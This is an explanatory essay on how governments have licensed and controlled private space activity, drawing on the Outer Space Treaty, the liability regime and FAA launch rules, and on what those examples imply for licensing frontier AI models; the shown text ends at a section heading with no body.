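# Licensing and state control of space, IVF and the internet, and what carries over to frontier AI

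## What licensing is and why new technologies are hard to regulate

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. It usually comes with conditions, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it. Governments license drivers, surgeons and nuclear reactors. Over the past half-century some of them have also used licences, alongside treaties, contracts and control of public funds, to limit what companies and laboratories may do with rockets, human embryos and computer networks. Since 2023 politicians, academics and some AI companies have proposed licences for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These proposals raise the questions of how governments have made private actors obey limits on new technologies and whether the same means would work on the companies that build frontier models.

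### Licences and their neighbours

A licensing system starts with a ban. Nobody may drive a car on a public road, for example, until a driving licence lifts that ban for a person who has passed a test, and a court can reimpose it. Registration does not exclude people as unfit. When parents register a birth, the registrar cannot refuse to record it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a study by lawyers and computer scientists of US proposals, distinguishes the two by the work that officials have to do. An agency normally reviews the case and deliberates before granting a licence, whereas registration is closer to ticking a box so that the government knows who is doing what.

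Official names are a poor guide to whether a scheme is a licence, so the test is whether an official can refuse permission. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, for example, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each product's use before approving it, so the registration is in effect a licence.

Product approval is similar to a licence, but it applies to a thing and covers only one design. To sell a vaccine in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label, then waits for a review and sometimes an inspection. US law also calls this approval a licence. A manufacturer that changes its vaccine cannot assume that the approval still holds, whereas a driver may change cars without taking a new test.

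Liability, unlike licensing, applies after harm has occurred. A shopkeeper needs nobody's permission to mop the floor, but if a customer slips on it and breaks a wrist, a court can make the shopkeeper pay. The prospect of paying is supposed to make shopkeepers careful. This works only if someone can trace the harm to its cause and the defendant has enough money to cover it.

None of this applies to a voluntary commitment, such as a supermarket's promise to use less plastic, which the supermarket can drop without breaking the law. In Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Brian Rappert reviews British efforts to draft codes of conduct to keep life-science research out of biological weapons. He found that the codes mostly described what practitioners already did, although drafting them raised awareness and helped people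 agree on an agenda. US federal policy on frontier AI currently leans toward voluntary commitments. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution, explicitly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

Conditions on public money are firmer. A university laboratory that accepts a government grant must follow the funder's rules on dangerous chemicals or risk losing the grant. For the comparison with AI, a limit is binding if a private actor must obey it or else face a legal penalty or lose access to something it needs, so these rules qualify. But they bind only those who need the funder's money. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on the governance of technology (Chesterman 2025), reports that the US government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic AI research in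 2021, and that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models on Stanford's AI Index. Conditions on research grants would barely affect firms that can fund their own work, though governments also buy AI services and could attach conditions to those purchases.

### The four parts of a licence

Every licence needs a defined activity, a test for applicants, an authority able to judge whether they pass, and a penalty severe enough to deter violations. The gun licences that some US states require are a simple example. The activity is owning or carrying a gun. Applicants must pass a certified safety course, have no felony convictions, and attend an interview with a police officer or other official. Anyone who skips the process risks prosecution.

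Because guns are easy to recognise, it is easy to overlook how much licensing depends on a definition that lets an outsider tell whether the licensed activity is going on. Guha and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where the line between "AI" and older software that supports clinical decisions is blurry. A narrow definition leaves out systems that the legislature meant to cover, while a broad one includes harmless programs and gives the agency more than it can handle. When they wrote, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held over 120,000 of them.

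Licensing tests differ mostly in how much they leave to the official's discretion. Occupational licences tend to prescribe the education, training and examinations in advance. Officials decide export licences case by case, on the facts of the transaction. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a commercial reactor, members of the public can also send comments or take part in hearings. With a prescribed test, applicants know what to prepare for. Discretion works better for a product that nobody foresaw, but it depends heavily on the official's competence.

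That competence takes time to build. The authority has to write the criteria, judge applications against them, monitor licence holders and revoke licences when necessary, and each job needs people who understand the technology. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates that setting up an agency, eligibility criteria and pre-market standards for AI would take months, if not years.

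Even heavy fines give people little reason to comply if officials do not impose them. In the US, sponsors of clinical trials must enter their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Almost 55% of the trials in one sample still broke the rules, and Guha and colleagues report that officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided punishing anyone. This is a registration duty rather than a licence, but the same lesson applies to licensing.

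### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that can supply all four parts still has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the controls. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

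Guha and colleagues offer an example of the early half. In 2010 the biologist Craig Venter announced the first life form to come out of a computer, which was followed by a congressional hearing and alarm about home-made bioweapons. The feared disasters did not happen, and amateur biology has so far been far more benign than either its supporters or its opponents expected. Guha and colleagues compare this alarm to the fear that chatbots will help people make pathogens, and warn against rushing to regulate. The example shows that early fears can be wrong, but not that they usually are. Their comparison of ChatGPT's bioweapons knowledge with Wikipedia's is also little evidence about later and stronger models.

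Established technologies are hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other things grow up around a technology until changing it means changing them too. In one of his examples, electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looks correct and the planners build again. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, yet each round makes the alternatives look more expensive. Collingridge thought technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure were especially prone to entrenchment, including nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

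Collingridge offered an answer to his dilemma, though people often cite it as if it were hopeless. Since decision-makers will get things wrong, he argued, they should prefer choices that they can reverse cheaply. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the "control cost", and he recommended keeping several technical options open and monitoring technologies for as long as people can still argue about them. Critics have replied that his division into early and late is too simple, because engineers and users work out what a technology is for in the middle of its development. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide which "affected" people should have a say. His advice is still useful for judging a licence. A licensing decision is much easier to reverse if an authority can tighten or relax the licence's conditions than if Parliament must rewrite them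 each time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a very similar problem in AI the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about the risks is slow to appear. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The risk of acting early differs slightly from the one Collingridge described, because the regulation itself can become the entrenched mistake.

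### The pacing problem

Law can also arrive late because making it takes a long time. Scholars call this the pacing problem. Law changes more slowly than the thing it governs, and would do so even if everyone knew exactly what the harms were. Andrew Askland, in his introduction to the collection by Marchant and colleagues, gives privacy rules as an example. Drafters write them for the information technology of the moment, and by the time the rules apply, companies have moved on to practices that the wording does not cover.

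Legislators sometimes write laws in a way that makes them go out of date. The US Congress tied the clean-up duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard without allowing for the standard to change, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Gary Marchant, in his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have if anything become slower while technology has accelerated. As a result, he argues, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

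The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, forces a review, but legislators often renew the law without much thought. If regulators set broad principles instead of detailed rules, companies complain that they do not know how to comply, and the principles can become detailed rules over time anyway. Legislators can also write a special statute for one technology, but Lyria Bennett Moses warns that such statutes tend to be based on a state of the art that will not last. Regulators could save effort by waiting until a product is nearly ready for sale before studying it. Askland thinks this is a mistake, since a regulator who follows a technology from the start learns it more easily and may influence the design while engineers can still change it.

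### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer gathers enormous amounts of text and computer code and trains the model on the simple task of predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The model develops abilities such as translating and debugging software through this training, without anyone programming them in, and the developer finds out afterwards how good they are.

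Further training, called post-training, then shapes the model for particular uses, for instance by making it follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international assessment, a growing share of the effort to improve models goes into this stage.

Before a model is released, staff and sometimes outside experts test whether it can, for example, help someone make a chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and how reliably its safeguards hold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential paper in which academics and AI company staff argued for oversight. They wanted the test results to decide the release, with outcomes ranging from no restrictions to no release. They also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and that testers can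 miss one nobody thought to look for.

The developer can release a model as a chatbot or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it. In both cases the developer can keep the model on computers it controls, and so can alter or withdraw it. If the developer instead publishes the model's parameters, anyone can copy, run and change this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model's abilities can also change after release, because users can train it further, find better prompts or connect it to other tools. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator might clear a model as too weak to worry about and later discover that an add-on has taken it over the threshold. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, release and later monitoring, so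 that one failure does less damage.

General-purpose AI models are awkward for a licensing authority because they can do many different tasks, including ones that their developers did not plan for. A good pre-market test imitates real use, as crash tests copy the collisions that cars commonly have. Guha and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for a technology that researchers describe as "taskless". The problem mostly goes away when AI has a stated use. The FDA approved its first medical device with machine learning in 1995 and had approved 950 AI devices by August 2024, each for a medical purpose that reviewers could judge it against.

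A regulator may not need to test everything a model can do if it cares about a short list of severe harms. This is roughly the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, who define frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute, and Guha and colleagues objected that machine-learning research had no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. The disagreement is largely about whether testers can measure the few capabilities that matter. If they can, the model's breadth is only an inconvenience, but otherwise the second part of the licence is missing.

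### Why space, IVF and the internet

Private actors became important in space, IVF and the internet, and governments controlled each technology differently, so their approaches can be compared. Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024) groups the same three. In his review of the book, Chesterman calls her decision to start after the Second World War somewhat arbitrary and notes that she largely keeps to the United States and Britain. Both choices limit what can be inferred from the comparison. Medicines, aviation and nuclear power also have long licensing records, and studying them might lead to different conclusions.

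Spaceflight began as a contest between two governments, and states agreed its basic rules in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, well before private companies were launching rockets under licence. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised outside the body, started with a small medical team in England and a first birth in 1978. Britain had no law for it at the time, and moved from a voluntary scheme to compulsory licensing with criminal penalties. The US government paid for much of the early internet. It set conditions on who could use the public network and for what, controlled the domain name system through contracts for running it, and required licences to export encryption software.

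## Space: state programmes and the treaty that makes governments answer for companies

In the early 1960s a company could design and pay for a satellite but could not put it into orbit itself, because only the American and Soviet governments had rockets powerful enough, most of them adapted from missiles. To test its Telstar communications satellite in July 1962, the telephone company AT&T had to buy a launch from NASA, the US civilian space agency. The US government did not need a licensing law to stop a private satellite, because it could refuse to sell the launch.

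### Comsat, a company on the state's terms

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which the US Congress passed a month after Telstar flew, set out how private business would take part in a global satellite network. It authorised one corporation, which became known as Comsat. This was to be a for-profit company, not a government agency, but the President chose its founders with the Senate's consent. These "incorporators" arranged the first sale of shares and served as the first board. Kennedy nominated them on 4 October 1962, according to a chronology by Comsat.

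Once the shareholders had met, the President appointed only three of the fifteen directors. Telecommunications carriers such as AT&T elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. Congress limited the carriers together to half of the voting shares and let no single carrier vote for more than three directors.

The government controlled Comsat mainly from outside its board. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which already regulated telephone and radio companies, approved the satellite system's technical design, licensed the ground stations and regulated the rates. Comsat needed the FCC's consent to borrow money or to issue shares after the first sale. NASA had to provide launches at Comsat's request and expense, but only for a system that the FCC had approved.

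The government also had much more control over Comsat than an ordinary licence would give it. If the Secretary of State advised that a link to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to make Comsat provide it. Comsat had to tell the State Department about its business negotiations abroad. If Comsat violated the Act or acted against the Act's purposes, the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene. Congress also kept the right to rewrite the Act at any time.

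These controls suited a single company that Congress had designed and that could buy launches from only one provider. They were not a general rule for private business in space. Many have since lapsed, including NASA's duty to provide launches, which ended on 17 March 2000, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

### The bargain between Moscow and Washington

In June 1962, while the Act was still before Congress, Soviet diplomats proposed a declaration that would have kept companies like Comsat out of space. It required space activities to be carried out "solely and exclusively by States", according to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962). The report also records an American proposal that launching states should pay for accidents without the victim having to prove fault. The delegates did not agree on either proposal.

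The 28-state committee in charge of the talks was the first permanent UN body to decide by consensus (van Eijk 2025, *The exclusive making of space law*). Neither the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private companies, nor the United States, which wanted to leave them alone, could therefore win by outvoting the other.

The compromise appeared in the United Nations' *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 13 December 1963. Companies could operate in space, but a state had to authorise them, supervise them continuously and answer for what they did. The declaration was not binding in the way a treaty is.

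When negotiations on a treaty began in 1966, the Soviet draft repeated this compromise almost word for word. The American draft had no equivalent, but the US delegate readily accepted the Soviet clause. He asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities", according to *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), an account by two NASA lawyers. They called Comsat the obvious example of what the clause covered. Federal agencies already authorised and regulated Comsat, so US officials probably expected the clause to require little change.

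The delegates argued much longer over international organisations. The Soviet delegation would not let states escape responsibility by acting through an organisation, but it also refused to give organisations the same standing as states. The final text makes an organisation and its member states jointly responsible for complying with the treaty. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and came into force that October. Article VI contains the bargain over private companies.

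### Article VI, phrase by phrase

Article VI begins by making states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. This is a large departure from ordinary international law, under which a state does not normally answer for a private person's acts unless that person exercises governmental authority or acts under the state's direction, or the state adopts the act as its own. Robison, in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment*, gives the example of the students who seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible because its government had endorsed and prolonged the siege. In space, if a company's mission breaches the treaty, its government is responsible even if the government had nothing to do with the mission.

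The treaty does not define "national activities". If a French citizen runs a Brazilian company that launches from Kazakhstan, any of the three countries might have a claim to regulate it. Scholars developed three competing theories of what the phrase means, but *Scoping National Space Law* (von der Dunk, 2019) argues that the laws states have passed are better evidence. In 2013 the UN General Assembly recommended that each state regulate activities from its territory and those of its citizens and companies abroad, while avoiding duplicating another state's regulation. Most states with space laws do roughly this, but *Authorization of Space Activities* (Aoki, Jah and Hobe) notes that some cover only their territory or only their nationals.

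States must also assure that national activities conform to the treaty. This is a fairly light burden for a company. The law professor Matthew Schaefer gave a Senate subcommittee a short checklist for it (Schaefer (2017), in *Statement of Matthew P. Schaefer*). Officials would ask whether a mission claims territory on the Moon or another celestial body, interferes with foreign missions, risks contaminating another world or disregards someone else's ownership of a spacecraft. They would also ask whether the company would accept visits to any station it builds on a celestial body.

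The next sentence provides that private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Authorisation could be a licence, a certificate or some other official permission. Dembling and Arons thought the sentence called for at least "a certain minimum of licensing", with enforcement.

It is less clear what counts as continuing supervision. Schaefer would accept an annual report from the company, plus notice of any important change of plan. Moriba Jah, writing in Aoki and colleagues, takes the phrase to mean that every activity is watched, and he is sure that no government does this. He proposes refusing authorisation to any company that will not hand over the data needed to supervise it. This would at least help officials get the data, since they have far more power over a company before launch than after it.

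The treaty also does not specify which state is the "appropriate" one. The negotiators' working text, printed in the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), used "the State concerned", which was no clearer. Von der Dunk reasons that the appropriate state must be one of the states responsible for the activity, and that the others may add their own licensing. A company with ties to several countries could therefore need more than one licence. It could also move to the country with the least demanding rules, as shipowners do when they register under a flag of convenience.

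### Who pays when something falls

Article VII makes a state liable for damage if it launches the object responsible, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. This test differs from the one in Article VI, so a country may have to pay for damage caused by a foreign company's satellite because the rocket took off from its territory. India wanted the article to make states "absolutely" liable. Australia's delegate replied that absolute liability would need limits to be fair, and the negotiators left the details for a later agreement.

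That agreement was the Liability Convention of 1972. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay whether or not anyone was at fault. If it damages another spacecraft in orbit, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. A victim's government can bring the claim through diplomatic channels without the victim first going to court in the launching state. If negotiations don't settle the claim within a year, either government can ask for a three-member claims commission. The commission's decision is a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

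If a private rocket drops a spent stage on a farmhouse in another country, the farmer's government can claim compensation from the launching state. The launching state owes it even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Its taxpayers bear the loss unless its own law lets it recover the money from the company.

Because a state may have to pay for damage a company causes in space activities, it has its own reason to make the company careful, and licensing helps it do so. Officials can examine the rocket before it flies, refuse permission if it looks too dangerous, and require the company to carry insurance. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 makes operators indemnify the government against claims. Von der Dunk observes that states are inclined to license any private activity for which they might have to pay, even where no treaty formally obliges them to.

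### Cosmos 954

The best-known claim under the convention involved a government satellite. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-western Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area of snow and ice. Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the pieces.

The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as the staff's regular pay. Because the debris had fallen on land, Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had made a mistake.

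The difficulty for Canada's claim was the convention's definition of "damage", which covers death, injury and harm to health, as well as loss of or damage to property. The debris had not hurt anyone, and Canada was claiming the cost of finding and removing it. Canada argued that radioactive material had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this amounted to damage to property. It also relied on general principles of international law.

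In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed, without admitting liability. The two governments settled by negotiation, so no commission ever decided whether clean-up costs count as damage. Canada still got a substantial sum from a superpower it could not have forced to pay, but its case was unusually simple because nobody disputed whose satellite it was. The settlement is only indirect evidence about private companies, since there was no private operator for the Soviet Union to license or sue.

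### Does Article VI bind American companies?

A treaty binds the governments that join it, and each country's constitution determines whether the treaty also binds companies there. In the United States, some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning they operate as federal law without further legislation. Others become enforceable as federal law only after Congress passes a statute.

The point matters for missions that no existing US statute clearly covers. In a 1999 draft letter, officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, withheld approval from a company planning a nuclear-powered space tug because no agency would oversee the tug in orbit. The space lawyer Laura Montgomery argues in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (2018) that Article VI gives officials no power to block a mission for that reason.

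Montgomery relies on *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Members of the United Nations undertake in its Charter to comply with rulings of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court held that the President could not make state courts follow one of these rulings without legislation. Montgomery argues that the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "shall require authorization" is a similar promise of future action. Before anyone can apply it, somebody has to decide which activities need permission, what form the permission takes and how often officials check on the holder. In her view, these decisions belong to Congress, which has so far made them one activity at a time, for satellite transmissions, launches, re-entry and photographing the Earth.

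Montgomery's historical evidence is weaker. Arthur Goldberg, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing. He had not identified Article VI, and Montgomery infers that it was not self-executing. Dembling, a member of the US delegation, wrote with Arons that Article VI would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" even once private spaceflight became commonplace. This does not necessarily contradict her, because they described the prohibition as a treaty obligation, which leaves open whether an American company could break US law by ignoring it.

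Schaefer answers that the United States owes the duty to other countries whether or not Article VI is self-executing. If it lets companies operate without authorisation, other governments may retaliate by cutting those companies off from customers and partners. He also points out that Congress told the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, to carry out the launch statute consistently with US treaty obligations, so he thinks officials can take Article VI into account. Montgomery replies that a general responsibility for foreign policy does not let an agency invent a prohibition, and that Congress chose not to give the FAA authority over activities in orbit.

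Both can be largely right, because a company might break no American law while the United States breaches the treaty. Montgomery has the stronger case on domestic law. The Obama administration proposed a new authorisation system for activities in orbit, and Schaefer himself observes that it would already have had some authority there if it had believed Article VI was self-executing.

Montgomery and Schaefer disagree about how much the treaty leaves to Congress. In *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies*, a post on her blog Ground Based Space Matters, Montgomery argues that each country may decide which activities need permission, and that Congress need not license someone to play the harp in space. Schaefer would also exempt trivial activities, such as brushing one's teeth in a space station. But he would not exempt a lunar brewery in advance, since its owner might land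 it on another country's equipment. His reading is closer to the text, which requires authorisation for "the activities of non-governmental entities" and does not limit this to activities that a legislature finds worrying.

### Gaps in the treaty

No international inspectorate checks whether governments supervise their companies. States may visit one another's stations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis, but they have no similar right to inspect a satellite factory or a control room. During the negotiations, Japan proposed that any state planning a potentially harmful experiment should have to tell the UN Secretary-General beforehand. The Soviet delegate refused to give the Secretary-General this role, and the proposal failed. Under the final treaty, a state must consult other countries if it expects its own or its nationals' activities to cause harmful interference, but it may go ahead after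 consulting them.

The treaty also has no fines or other set penalties. A government that never checks on its companies may face protests, lose foreign co-operation or receive a claim after something goes wrong. In 2019, von der Dunk surveyed national laws and found that a little over two dozen countries had rules for authorising and supervising private space activities, and some of those rules covered only launches or only satellite imaging. More than a hundred states had joined the treaty by then. Many of them had no private space industry to regulate, so the gap overstates how many were neglecting supervision, but nothing in the treaty forces them to prepare for such an industry.

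Governments were much less willing to accept further limits in 1979. The Moon Agreement declared the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committed its parties to set up an international regime for mining once mining became feasible. US officials defended the agreement, telling Congress that companies could mine in the meantime and would own what they extracted, according to documents that Schaefer cites. But the United States never joined, and neither did the Soviet Union, Russia or China. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn. In 2015 Congress passed a law entitling American citizens to own the resources they recover from asteroids and elsewhere in space.

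The timing probably explains part of the contrast. In 1967 governments promised to supervise an industry that barely existed, and the US government already supervised its main company. Joining the Moon Agreement meant accepting unknown future rules on who could profit from the Moon.

### What the controls depended on

Comsat had to accept the government's terms because it had nowhere else to buy a launch. Once companies could build their own rockets, governments needed statutes to replace that leverage. The treaty gave governments reasons to pass these statutes, but they had to write them themselves.

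Liability gives governments a strong reason to supervise companies whose rockets or satellites might fall on another country. Launches are hard to hide and start from somebody's territory, so the victim can usually work out which government to approach. Liability is a weaker reason when the damage happens in orbit, because the victim has to prove fault and may not know which of thousands of fragments hit its satellite. A government that lets its companies leave debris in orbit is therefore much less likely to have to pay compensation.

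## Rocket launches: how the US licence works

On 9 September 1982 a 36-foot rocket called Conestoga I took off from a Texas cattle ranch, carrying 40 gallons of water. It flew for ten and a half minutes and climbed 195 miles, becoming the first privately funded rocket to reach space, according to Space.com's *On this day in space! Sept. 9, 1982*. The United States did not issue launch licences at the time, so the rocket's owner, Space Services Incorporated of America, had to work out which existing laws might apply to a private rocket and get clearance under each one. By the FAA's count, this involved 18 agencies and 22 statutes.

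Art Dula, the company's lawyer, went through the main ones in *Private Sector Activities in Outer Space* (1985). The FAA took from March until September to exempt the flight from its rules on unmanned rockets. The FCC granted an experimental radio licence. NASA had no regulatory role in the launch, but it reviewed the rocket's safety before agreeing to provide the company with a Minuteman missile motor.

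US law lists rockets as munitions, so the State Department decided that the company needed an arms export licence, even though the rocket would launch from Texas and come down in the Gulf of Mexico. The approval arrived two days before the launch and covered only that flight. It required $100 million of insurance to cover payments that the United States might owe under a treaty. Dula thought the legal basis was doubtful, but with so little time left the company accepted the terms.

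Dula had an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but the FAA's own history, *Commercial Space Industry*, also calls the approvals time-consuming and says they prompted bills in Congress. One bill would have put the Commerce Department in charge of private launches, and another would have put the FAA in charge. In *The Perils of a NASA Space Monopoly*, a 1984 advocacy paper, the Heritage Foundation complained that launch companies might have to deal with 17 agencies, including the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms.

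President Reagan put the Department of Transportation in charge of commercial rocket launches and signed the Commercial Space Launch Act on 30 October 1984. Since then, anyone launching a non-government rocket from the United States has needed a licence, and so have some American citizens and companies launching abroad. Other agencies kept their powers, but the Act required the department to consult them and co-ordinate their requirements. The licensing of satellite radio and Earth imaging stayed with the agencies that already handled it.

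*Public Law 98-575* (1984) also required the Secretary of Transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches. The office that can refuse a launch licence therefore has a legal duty to help the industry grow. The FAA took over both jobs in 1995. A year later, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation but kept its duty to promote spaceflight.

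### What an applicant has to show

Since March 2026, all launch and re-entry licences have come under Part 450 of the FAA's regulations, which replaced four older sets of rules, according to the FAA (2026). Part 450 is "performance-based", meaning it sets the safety result and lets the company propose how to achieve it. By contrast, the older rules for expendable rockets required a highly reliable abort system on any guided rocket, whether or not its failure could endanger many people.

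The current rules, in the eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements*, begin with a policy review. The applicant reports any foreign owner of 10% or more of the company, the planned flight path and where used stages will fall. The FAA consults the Defense and State Departments and must approve the launch on policy grounds unless it finds a danger to national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations.

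The payload review covers what the rocket carries. The owner describes the satellite's hazardous and radioactive materials, its orbit, what it will do during its lifetime and any plans for disposing of it. The FAA does not review anything that the FCC or the Commerce Department regulates. The review adds little for an ordinary communications satellite, but it may be the only time that American officials examine an unusual spacecraft's mission as a whole.

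The safety review takes the most technical work. The company submits drawings of the rocket, lists of propellants and explosives, and an analysis of how the rocket might fail. It must also appoint a safety official who can examine any part of the operation and report directly to the mission director. The FAA can ask for enough data to repeat the analysis itself. A company may replace most of the technical requirements with its own method if it "clearly and convincingly" shows that the method is equally safe, but it cannot replace the main limits on public risk.

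### The risk limits and a worked sum

The FAA limits the danger to the public as a whole by capping expected casualties, the average number of serious injuries and deaths that a launch is calculated to cause. The eCFR's *Safety Requirements* sets the cap at 1 in 10,000 per launch. If companies made 10,000 launches at that limit, they would seriously injure or kill one member of the public on average. The total includes casualties from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch facilities have separate limits.

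A simplified calculation for debris multiplies three numbers for each way the rocket might fail: the probability of the failure, the area in which the debris would injure anyone present, and the number of people per square kilometre where it lands. Adding up the results gives the expected casualties. The numbers below are for an invented rocket with no abort system.

| What goes wrong | Probability | Dangerous debris area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
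|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explodes above the cleared coast | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| Veers off course and breaks up over a town | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.00005 |
| Upper stage fails and falls on distant farmland | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.00002 |
| Total | | | | 0.00009 |

The total is 0.9 in 10,000, so the rocket just passes. More than half of the risk comes from the least likely failure. If the chance of the rocket reaching the town were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the total would rise to 1.4 in 10,000 and the rocket would fail. The company cannot measure such a small probability by flying the rocket a few times, so it has to rely on engineering models. The rules require these models to give results at least as cautious as the evidence from past accidents and tests. Rocket engineers can list the main failures and estimate each number, which is much harder for an AI model.

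A low average can also be unfair to someone who lives next to the launch site, so the FAA limits individual risk too. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty in any one launch. A company must also keep aircraft out of areas where the chance of a dangerous debris strike would exceed 1 in 1,000,000.

Another rule covers disasters that are very unlikely but would hurt many people. It applies to the average number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens. If that average is above 1 in 1,000, the company must take extra precautions. If the invented rocket broke up over the town, the average would be 0.001 times 500, or half a casualty, which is 500 times the threshold. The company would normally have to fit a highly reliable system for ending the flight before the rocket reached the town, even though the rocket met the limit on overall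 risk. The only alternative would be to persuade the FAA that the rocket's record of reliability was good enough.

### Insurance and the government's share

To hold a licence, a company must also be able to pay for an accident. Within 90 days of a request, the FAA calculates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss it considers reasonably likely, according to the eCFR's *Determination of maximum probable loss*. For injuries and damage to outsiders, the FAA ignores losses with less than a 1 in 10 million chance. The company must then buy insurance for the maximum probable loss. The eCFR caps this at $500 million or the most that the world insurance market offers at a reasonable price, whichever is less.

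The government may pay up to another $1.5 billion above the insured amount, adjusted for inflation since 1989 (eCFR), which is now well over $3 billion. Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss at $200 million and a rocket causes $300 million of damage to a town. The insurer would pay the first $200 million and the government could pay the remaining $100 million. But Congress would have to approve the money, and the government would not cover damage caused by the company's wilful misconduct. The company would have to pay for any loss above the government's limit.

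The participants in a launch also sign cross-waivers, in which each agrees to bear its own losses and not to sue the others. If a rocket destroys a customer's satellite, the customer generally cannot sue the launch company. The waivers prevent an expensive chain of lawsuits among companies that knew the risks, and let them insure their own property. They do not prevent an injured bystander from suing.

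The government's promise to pay is a subsidy, since a company would otherwise have to buy more insurance or risk bankruptcy. But the United States is already liable to foreign victims under the space treaties, so it would bear part of the risk even without the promise. Congress has always made the promise temporary. The 2015 renewal covered only licences for which the FAA received a complete application by 30 September 2025, so coverage for later applications depends on a further extension.

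### Environmental review and the 180-day clock

The FAA must consider a launch's environmental effects before it issues a licence, mainly under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their decisions, but it does not forbid them to approve something harmful. The study can still lead an agency to impose conditions. In June 2022 the FAA finished reviewing SpaceX's plans to fly its very large Starship rocket from Boca Chica, Texas, and required the company to take more than 75 measures to reduce effects on wildlife, beach access and other local concerns.

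The 1984 Act gave the government 180 days to decide on an application. After 120 days it must tell the applicant about any unresolved issue. But the 180 days begin only when the FAA accepts the application as complete enough to review. Before then, the FAA must agree to some of the company's methods, including the method for calculating flight risk, and companies may spend months in discussions. The FAA can also pause the 180-day count if it needs more information.

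A licence lasts up to five years and often covers many launches of the same family of rockets. The company must apply for a modification if it changes anything important to safety, such as the flight path, and the FAA can alter the conditions at any time. This is close to Collingridge's advice to choose controls that are easy to revise.

### Inspections and accidents

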